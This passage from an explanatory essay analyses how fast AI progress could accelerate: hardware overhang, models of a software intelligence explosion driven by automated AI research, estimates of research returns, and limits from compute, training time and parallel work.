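At the current growth rate, a 10,000-fold gap closes in under four years even if AI doesn't help with research. Doubling the pace of software progress saves only about a year, because hardware keeps growing at its old rate. For takeoff to last only a few months, either AI must speed up research far more than twofold or the gap must be small.

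The size of the gap therefore matters more than anything else in the table, and it has the least evidence behind it. Davidson estimated it from what Astral Codex Ten calls "hand-wavy considerations". Newer models rely more on measurements. The AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), uses METR's coding tests, which rate each task by how long it takes a human expert, to estimate the effective compute needed to automate programming. These tests are a firmer starting point than neurons, but the estimate still requires extrapolating beyond the tasks today's AI can do.

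Updating only the inputs to Davidson's model brings its forecast date for full automation of the economy forward by more than a decade, to around 2030. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 rerun, used Epoch AI's figures to raise yearly growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold, and accounted for AI already automating a little research. Its most aggressive scenario put full automation in 2026, which is almost over.

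### Hardware overhang

In all of these models, software improves fairly smoothly while chips accumulate. A sudden fall in the compute requirement could create a hardware overhang, in which far more compute exists than the best software needs. Developers could then use new software at scale immediately.

Suppose, for illustration, that an undiscovered algorithm could train human-level AI with 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the largest affordable training run is also 10²⁶ FLOP this year and grows fourfold every year. If researchers find the algorithm now, training the first human-level AI will take the largest run they can afford, and they must wait five years for enough chips to train a version with 1,000 times the compute. If they find it five years from now, they can train the larger version immediately, and human-level AI may be only a brief stage on the way to something much stronger.

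An overhang also affects how many copies developers can run. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, could run 100,000 copies if each needed Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, which is also 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. If the software needed only a hundredth of that, the same data centre could run ten million.

If human-level AI needs little compute but is discovered late, an abrupt takeoff is more likely, because many chips will already be available to run it. If it needs a great deal of compute, chips will be scarce when it arrives, and further progress will have to wait for factories to make more unless software improves quickly. Byrnes's scenario is an extreme case of this hardware overhang, in which a handful of chips is enough for human-level AI while the world's data centres are running language models. The jump would be smaller if, as Byrnes's critic Ryan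 expects, an inefficient version came first and took up the spare hardware.

The same reasoning led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to argue that AGI would be safer if it came sooner. With fewer chips available, it would have less spare compute to use, and takeoff would be slower. A temporary ban on large training runs might make the eventual takeoff faster if companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during the ban.

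But starting early leaves less time before takeoff in exchange for more time during it, which may be a bad trade. Useful AI also attracts investment, as in Davidson's model, so building it early leads companies to buy more chips. The argument was strongest before the recent construction of giant data centres, which greatly increased the amount of hardware that a more efficient algorithm could use.

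### Are brains already near the limit?

A large overhang is possible only if software can suddenly become much more efficient. Jacob Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that this is unlikely because the brain is already close to the practical limit, where a designer can improve one quality, such as energy use, only by giving up another, such as speed or size.

Part of Cannell's case concerns energy. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts. A machine that did the same with a millionth of the energy would use less per operation than the practical physical minimum for reliable computing that erases information. Some hypothetical computers could avoid this limit by never erasing anything, but he expects them to be huge, slow or fragile.

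The other part concerns software. Neural circuits have been evolving for half a billion years, and distant branches of the animal kingdom have arrived at similar designs. AI researchers have since rediscovered many of them. Cannell compares this with video games, where programmers learned to use nearly all of each new console's capacity within a few years, though even the best engineer could not get a modern game engine to run on a 1970s Atari.

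Cannell estimates from the brain's speed and a 32-year education that training human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP on ordinary AI chips, which is roughly the scale of GPT-4's training. He argues that this limits how fast an AI could redesign itself. When he wrote, the world had fewer than a million top AI chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If human-level AI took 10²⁶ FLOP and the next level took ten times as much, one round of self-improvement would occupy all of those chips for ten days, so an AI could not become vastly superhuman overnight.

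Yudkowsky, by contrast, is confident that a skilled builder would need fewer operations for human-level AI than the brain uses, because a fast sequential machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, but the reverse isn't always possible. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain must work in parallel, while a chip can do billions of steps a second one after another. He also thinks the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as the thermodynamic minimum.

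Cannell answers that the chips behind recent AI are massively parallel. The history of the field supports him on that point, but it doesn't show that the brain's algorithm is close to the best one. Carlsmith notes that evolution had to fit the brain inside a skull, feed it, describe it in a small genome and build it by modifying earlier brains, and engineers face none of these limits. Overall, Carlsmith was more convinced by the reasons to think less compute would be enough than by the reasons to think more is necessary.

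Energy efficiency also matters less to a company than to an animal. A machine that used 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts would draw 200 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $20 an hour, which is less than many professionals charge.

Even Cannell's estimate allows for an overhang. If the largest training runs have grown by a factor of 3.6 a year in the roughly three years since GPT-4, they now use around 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 10 to 1,000 times what Cannell thinks human-level AI requires. No model yet does all the work a person can, so either the requirement is higher than he thinks or much better software remains to be found. In the second case, a sudden improvement in software could be worth up to a factor of 1,000, or about three years of progress at the current rate.

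## Could AI speed up its own software progress without more hardware?

AI could leap ahead on existing chips through a much better algorithm, found by insight or luck. It could also do so through many ordinary improvements, if AI did the research itself. More efficient software lets the same data centre run more copies of the AI, and more copies should find the next improvement sooner. If this loop fits years of advances into months or less without additional hardware, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

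Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps growing.

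Suppose instead that the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. They then last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress keeps getting faster. Since the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

### The standard equation

Most models of the loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe research in general:

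dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, L is the number of researchers and k is a constant. The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, or the percentage by which efficiency rises in a given time:

growth rate = k × L^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, they make progress only 2^0.75, or about 1.68, times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate a given team can achieve falls by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

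As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI can do all of it, L is the number of copies that the available chips can run. With a fixed stock of chips, that number is proportional to A, so A can replace L in the equation, with k adjusted to account for the number of chips:

growth rate = k × A^λ ÷ A^β = k × A^(λ−β)

As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if β is greater. The condition for a rising growth rate is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

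The ratio λ/β is also the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Doubling effort, L, multiplies the top of the fraction by 2^λ. For the growth rate to stay the same, the bottom must grow by the same factor, which takes λ/β doublings of efficiency, A. When effort grows at a steady percentage rate, current and cumulative effort double equally often, so it makes no difference which one is counted.

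Toby Ord, whose work comes up below, uses r for the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt once AI does the research, which is 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, Ord's r is 1.25, while the ratio λ/β is 1.5. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. From here on, r means the ratio.

The table follows this example from a first doubling of six months and compares it with the same two values swapped.

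| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second doubling | 5.0 months | 7.1 months |
| Third doubling | 4.2 months | 8.5 months |
| Fourth doubling | 3.6 months | 10.1 months |
| All later doublings included | 38 months | no limit |

In the first case, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.25, or 1.19, so the next doubling takes 84 percent as long. In the second case, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last.

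In the accelerating case, progress takes about 34 months to become ten times as fast as at the start, and by then efficiency has risen 10,000-fold. The equation then implies infinitely many further doublings in the next four months. No real process can do that, so the equation must stop describing reality before month 38.

### What past research suggests about r

As long as people do the research, an r above 1 doesn't cause an explosion, because companies still have to hire every extra researcher. But the record of human research lets us estimate r before AI takes over the work. If efficiency doubled every 8 months while the number of researchers doubled every 12, r would be 12 divided by 8, or 1.5.

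Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several kinds of software, most of them calculated by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

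The last figure is Eth and Davidson's own very rough estimate. They compared a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. They consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to modern AI, but the uncertainty range for that field is 0.8 to 2.4.

They then adjusted the numbers by judgement. Estimates based on training efficiency leave out entirely new abilities and improvements that developers make after training, and each omission might double r. This gave a range of 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year, and a fixed stock might make ideas harder to find. In March 2025, they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that hardware stayed constant once AI could do all AI research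 and that nobody chose to slow it down. The adjustments are larger than the gap between most of the original estimates and 1, so the result depends on them at least as much as on the data.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting the different authors who had published papers in each field. Their central estimates lay between 1.2 and 1.9. The ranges they thought 90 percent likely to contain the true values were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three extend well below 1. They concluded that a software explosion is hard to rule out, but that their measures of both effort and progress are very imperfect.

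The author count is a weak point because it treats a beginner and a leading researcher as equal and depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Chan and colleagues point out that leaving out neighbouring fields distorts r only if those fields grew at a different rate. If the number of authors doubled every 12 months but the effort that mattered doubled every 8 months, an estimated r of 1.5 would really be 1.

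Growing compute may also have inflated the estimates, because some of the gains credited to researchers may have required larger training runs. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the same innovations doubled efficiency about 12 times in a large run but only about 4 times in a run a millionth of the size. An r of 1.5 measured on the large run would therefore be about 0.5 on the small one. This comparison is extreme, since a software explosion would begin with today's very large runs.

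Other errors could make the estimate of r too low. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, simply counting copies would understate how much making AI more capable adds to research.

It is also unclear what A should measure. Halving the compute needed to run an AI doubles the number of copies, as the equation requires. Halving the compute needed to train one lets a developer train a more capable system on the same chips, but nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. Nearly all the estimates for AI use training efficiency. The available figures make an r above 1 plausible, but they are too uncertain to establish whether r is above or below 1.

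### How quickly the pace could rise

Chan and colleagues worked out what Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would imply if they continued to hold after full automation.

1. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long.
3. For the pace to rise tenfold, efficiency must double about 8.5 times.
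4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, nine doublings take about 17 months.

After roughly a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks.

The λ in this calculation is strangely high. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas duplicated effort should keep λ at 1 or below. This affects the answer because r determines only whether progress accelerates, while how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. The table shows results for lower values of λ, with r kept at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

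| λ | β | Doublings before the pace is tenfold | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 16 | 30 months |

Even with the same r, the time to a tenfold pace nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

On the other hand, all three rows start at today's pace, which may be too slow once AI does the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in the time an expert would work in a day. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. This estimate assumes that future expert-level AI will need no more computation to run than today's models, and Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need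 thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of a person's thought.

If the extra workforce does arrive quickly, Eth and Davidson guess that it would cut efficiency's doubling time from about six months to one or two. The times in the table shrink in proportion to the first doubling time, so if that is one month, the pace would rise by a further factor of ten within about four to seven months.

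A fast start would matter even if r were below 1. In Eth and Davidson's calculation, if the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software then becomes about 30 times as good within ten months, a gain they consider roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from hardware and software combined. If r were 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

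An explosion also needs enough room for software to improve. By Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's compute, the largest training runs of early 2025 used about 100 times as much compute as a brain does in 30 years, so Eth and Davidson think software could become at least 100 times as efficient. If Jacob Cannell is right that the brain is near the practical limit, there may be little room for improvement beyond that. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden assume that AI able to do all AI research could still become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient.

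With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would make progress only about three times as fast. A millionfold gain would make it 32 times as fast, and a 10¹⁶-fold gain 10,000 times as fast. An r above 1 therefore leads to a dramatic explosion only if it stays above 1 over a very large range of improvement.

### When people still do part of the work

These calculations begin once AI does all AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when, before that point, the loop could keep progress accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing.

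Their condition follows one trip around the loop:

1. Better software makes AI more capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, making software three times as efficient adds about 7 points.
2. More capable AI makes research more productive. How much each point adds is the least certain quantity in the model.
3. More research effort makes software improve faster. Both efficiency and effort have recently tripled each year, which implies a return to research of about 1.

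For the next tripling of efficiency to come as quickly as the last, the 7 points must triple the effective research effort. With continuous compounding, that requires about 15 percent more research productivity per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from what companies' engineers report about their own speed-up, that the actual figure has been around 9 percent since the introduction of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs by themselves. At that rate, 7 points multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of 3, so AI speeds up progress, but not by enough to keep the acceleration going.

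The gap between 9 and 15 percent is small compared with the uncertainty. If the return to research were 1.5, within Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 10 percent. The comparison is loose because Cunningham and colleagues count chips as well as people in research effort. Other evidence would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not, the return to research is below 1.

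In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, and the paper gives evidence that the productivity gain from each point is increasing.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how AI could speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose that training has two stages, each using half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient reduces the total compute from 100 units to 55. Making it 100 times as efficient reduces the total to 50.5, and no further improvement to that stage can bring it below 50. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall unless AI learned to improve the other stage too. They call this a growth spurt and think it is likely to happen, because AI will probably help most where a computer can quickly check whether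 a change worked.

The acceleration could also be confined to certain abilities. AI might keep getting better at optimising programs, which is enough to sustain the feedback loop, while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check. Software progress would then accelerate dramatically without a matching acceleration in economic growth or general intelligence.

### Growth that accelerates forever without reaching infinity

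In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a definite date (a vertical asymptote on a graph), as the example did after 38 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this results from the choice of equation and does not follow from acceleration alone.

In the example, each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the last, and times that shrink by a fixed percentage add up to a finite total. But suppose each doubling took 6 months divided by its number in the sequence, giving 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months for the first five. These times also shrink towards zero, yet their total has no limit. The first ten doublings would take about 18 months, the first 100 would take 31 months, and the first 1,000 would take 45 months. Growth would keep accelerating and eventually overtake every exponential curve, but efficiency would still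 be finite on every date.

Ord gets approximately this pattern from the equation dA/dt = A log A. The growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount with each doubling of A, rather than by the same percentage. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one benefited slightly from having more colleagues. But Ord regards it as a narrow special case in models where every improvement feeds back into research immediately.

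### The time one round takes

Improvements take time to feed back into research. A new training method doesn't help until someone has trained a model with it. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time, by analogy with populations and nuclear chain reactions. It ranges from seconds for an AI rewriting the instructions and tools it works with, to months for a better way of training large models, to decades for a new chipmaking technology.

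Once progress comes in rounds, infinite growth by a fixed date becomes much harder to achieve. Ord's argument runs as follows:

1. Each round adds a finite amount to A. After any finite number of rounds, A is therefore still finite, however large the gains.
2. To reach infinity by a certain date, the loop must complete infinitely many rounds before it. The generation times must therefore shrink towards zero so quickly that their sum is finite.
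3. The gains from all those rounds must also add up to more than any fixed limit. Otherwise A would level off.

A passes every finite level before the date at which the generation times run out if and only if both requirements hold. Ord calls the requirement on generation times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps. He calls the requirement on gains the boundlessness condition.

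Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Suppose the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but the generation times have no finite sum, so A never reaches infinity. Now suppose the generation time in round n is 1/n^1.01, which shrinks only slightly faster, and each round adds just 1/n to A. These generation times have a finite sum and the total gain grows without limit, so A reaches infinity by a definite date.

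Generation time, the length of one round of improvement, is easy to confuse with doubling time. A loop that takes one month and doubles efficiency has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it. If every round took two months but multiplied efficiency by more than the last, the doubling time would shrink towards zero while the generation time stayed the same. Growth would be faster than exponential, but it could not reach infinity in a finite time.

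A fixed minimum length for each round changes the original example considerably. If λ is 0.75, β is 0.5 and each round brings exactly one doubling, the first three generations take 6.0, 5.0 and 4.2 months. The table gives the number of doublings completed with no minimum, a one-month minimum and a three-month minimum.

| Time since the start | No minimum | One-month minimum | Three-month minimum |
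|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 years | 17 | 14 | 9 |
| 4 years | infinite since month 38 | 26 | 13 |

With a minimum doubling time of three months, the acceleration ends after about 22 months. Efficiency then grows 16-fold a year, compared with fourfold at the starting pace. With a one-month minimum, the acceleration lasts almost a year longer, and efficiency then grows about 4,000-fold a year. Either minimum removes the asymptote, but growth is still extremely fast.

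The result is different if rounds have a minimum length but each gain is larger than the last. If rounds always lasted three months and each gain followed the standard equation, the number of digits in A would eventually grow by about a quarter every round. A would grow much faster than exponentially, but it would still be finite at every date.

Ord finds it plausible that each round would bring a similar percentage gain, and expects an explosion of this kind to go through several phases. Progress first follows the exponential trend set by human researchers. It accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, settles into a much faster exponential trend once that time can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as the software approaches some limit. That limit could be well below the best intelligence physically possible, for example because the AI lacks the right training data or because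 neural networks have their own limits. The fast exponential phase could be dangerous even without further acceleration, because if AI research ran ten times as fast as before, it would make a decade of progress every year.

This makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. The three columns of the table are identical for the first 22 months, so even with perfect measurements over that period, nobody could tell which one the world was in. Ord concludes that a measured r above 1 is only limited evidence that growth will explode, and suggests that AI companies report their generation times as well. The choice of scale also matters, because growth that is faster than exponential in one quantity may not be faster than exponential in its logarithm, whereas growth that reaches infinity does so in both.

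Ord's theorem does not refute Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold pace, because the case for a very fast takeoff does not depend on infinite growth. But in that calculation, efficiency would be doubling in about 16 days by the ninth doubling, whereas a large training run can now take three months or more. The theorem shows that either most of the improvement must come from rounds much shorter than that, or each training run must deliver roughly a 50-fold gain in efficiency.

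## Could limits on computing power, time or human work hold that progress back?

In the growth equation above, research labour is the only input that varies. Real AI research also needs chips for testing ideas, time for the tests to finish and, so far, people to do the work that AI does badly. A shortage of any of these could slow or stop a software intelligence explosion even if r is above 1. Economists have used company data to estimate how much a shortage of chips matters. They have models and arguments about the other limits, but hardly any measurements of how much those limits would slow research.

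### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

Machine learning researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they have tried it, and trying it takes compute. If all of a company's chips are busy, another million AI researchers may only add to the experiments waiting to run. The AI researchers also run on chips, so each one leaves fewer for experiments.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Labour here means thinking, whether people or AIs do it. With equal weight on the two inputs, the usual formula is:

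output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity. Suppose compute and labour both start at 1, which makes output 1, and labour then rises 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed.

- If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. The bracket comes to ½ + ½ × 1/1,000, or 0.5005, and output is 1 divided by that, or about 2.
- If σ is 2, ρ is ½. The square root of 1,000 is 31.6, so the bracket comes to 16.3, and output is the square of that, or about 266.

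The table gives output for other values.

| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

When the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. This ceiling also depends on the weights. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight of only 10 percent on compute, output could rise tenfold instead of twofold.

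Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that λ exceeding β is enough for the feedback loop to produce an explosion only if the elasticity is above 1. If it is exactly 1, λ must first be multiplied by labour's weight. With λ at 0.75, β at 0.5 and equal weights, the result is 0.375, which is below β, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

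### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at AI companies from how the companies responded to prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that wants to keep costs down uses more computing per employee, and the increase is larger the more easily chips can replace people. If the relative price halves, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much computing per employee, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much.

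They collected yearly figures for DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, which gave fewer than 30 data points. When they measured research compute in FLOP, the elasticity was 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy to substitute for each other. When they measured it in near-frontier experiments, whose size keeps pace with the company's largest training runs, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

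The estimates differ because each FLOP became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. For example, a hypothetical company's wages double while the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth. Its largest training run uses 100 times as many FLOP as before, so it costs ten times as much. Over the same period, the company's spending on research compute triples relative to its spending on staff.

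| Change over the period | Counting FLOP | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | × 0.1 | × 10 |
| Price relative to wages | × 0.05 | × 5 |
| Units per employee | × 60 | × 0.6 |
| Implied elasticity | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The company shifted its spending towards computing as the price per FLOP fell, which suggests that chips can replace people. But if computing is measured in experiments instead, its price rose, and the same shift suggests that the company couldn't manage without them.

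The weakest data is on research compute. Whitfill and Wu started from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

Later evidence suggests a very different ratio. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs of released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The figures were 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest, which at OpenAI was about nine times the cost of the final runs, paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased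 models and other research.

Both elasticities could change if the ratio rose or fell over time, but not if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year. Denain and Wu have only about a year of data for each company.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the elasticity findings inconclusive. A company could settle the question by giving its teams random amounts of staff and compute, but this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour would be cheaper, and asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

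### Do experiments have to keep growing?

Which of the two estimates to use depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. If they can, better software eases the chip shortage, because doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. If experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs, better software doesn't help, because it makes both more efficient in the same proportion. The company can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

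Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Researchers already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and with more work they might find better methods. But they can easily underrate innovations like the transformer in small tests, because such innovations save more compute at larger scales.

A simple missing insight would make computing power less of a limit if researchers could test it on a few chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. If each test takes ten chips for two weeks, as Byrnes expects for a brain-like algorithm, the company can run 260,000 tests a year. If each test takes 10,000 chips for a month, it can run only 120. Short code does not guarantee that a test needs few chips, though, since the transformer's code is also short and testing it can take many.

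In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson gives a historical reason to doubt that large experiments are essential. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were a bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and it did not. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against one slightly below 1, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and may have made up for the missing experiments. The leading companies may also have kept running as many experiments as before by buying a larger share of the world's chips.

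### Why Davidson expects chips to matter late

Davidson was responding to an Epoch AI post that used an elasticity of 0.7, taken from American manufacturing, as a guide to AI research. With equal weights, that value would limit software progress to five or six times today's pace. Estimates from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

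Davidson has several reasons for thinking that AI research is less constrained than this:

- The economic studies often cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. In an intelligence explosion it would change by many powers of ten, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.
- The studies count workers but ignore how clever or fast they are. Eight AI researchers in a survey were asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median, and their median guess was six times.
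- Studies of longer periods find elasticities closer to 1. Charles Jones has suggested that companies eventually invent ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AIs might do this in days or weeks.
- Large experiments are only one way to improve AI. AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop the unpromising ones early, generate training data, or build better tools around an existing model. The compute objection holds only if chips limit every one of these routes.

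Davidson then asks how much an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress on today's chips. Based partly on conversations with AI researchers, he finds it implausible that the ceiling is below ten times today's pace, and doubts that it is below 30 times. This puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower ceiling. Nobody has run such an experiment, so the disagreement rests on intuition.

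The exact elasticity within Davidson's range matters much more late in an explosion than at the start. According to the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 10 times as fast at the low end of the range and 32 times as fast at the high end. For a 100,000-fold increase, the figures are 20 and 316. Davidson concludes that compute probably would not block an explosion early on but could well do so after a few powers of ten. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

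### Training runs that last for months

Faster research doesn't shorten large training runs, which can take three months or more. Suppose that developing a new model takes 26 weeks of research followed by 13 weeks of training, or 39 weeks in total. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks to about 16 weeks. If AI makes it a hundred times as fast, the cycle still takes just over 13 weeks. Because the training time stays the same, the whole cycle can never become even three times as fast, however quick the research gets. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical study of the feedback loop, also concludes that once AI does research very quickly, the length of the development cycle becomes the limit.

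Developers can keep improving an existing model without repeating its main training run. They do this by repeating post-training, the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A company may therefore save time on the final run and still need more chips for research.

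More efficient training also helps. If software becomes ten times as efficient, training an equally able model takes nine days instead of 90. But a much better model will need a longer run, which uses up some of the time saved. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

### Can millions of researchers work at once?

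In the standard equation, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. With λ at 0.75, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 32,000 times as fast, fitting a year's work into 17 minutes. The economist Phil Trammell thinks this is implausible. His paper *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. Productivity will not double within ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

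Trammell sees two obstacles to doing AI research in parallel. Some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Researchers also need to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. AIs should be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their code and records. But copies also have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

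Trammell therefore adds a quantity called parallelization technology, which covers whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment, this technology sets a ceiling on how many researchers can contribute. What happens after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

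- If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard equation still applies.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

This weakens what past data can show about an explosion. If r is below 1, meaning software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, Trammell's model also rules out an explosion with fixed inputs. But if r is above 1, any of the three outcomes is possible in the model.

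Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so there is little historical evidence of how many can usefully work on a problem at once. He says the question "has barely been studied" and proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, with a fixed amount of time. Researchers could then see how large a group can get before extra agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

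### Tasks that people still have to do

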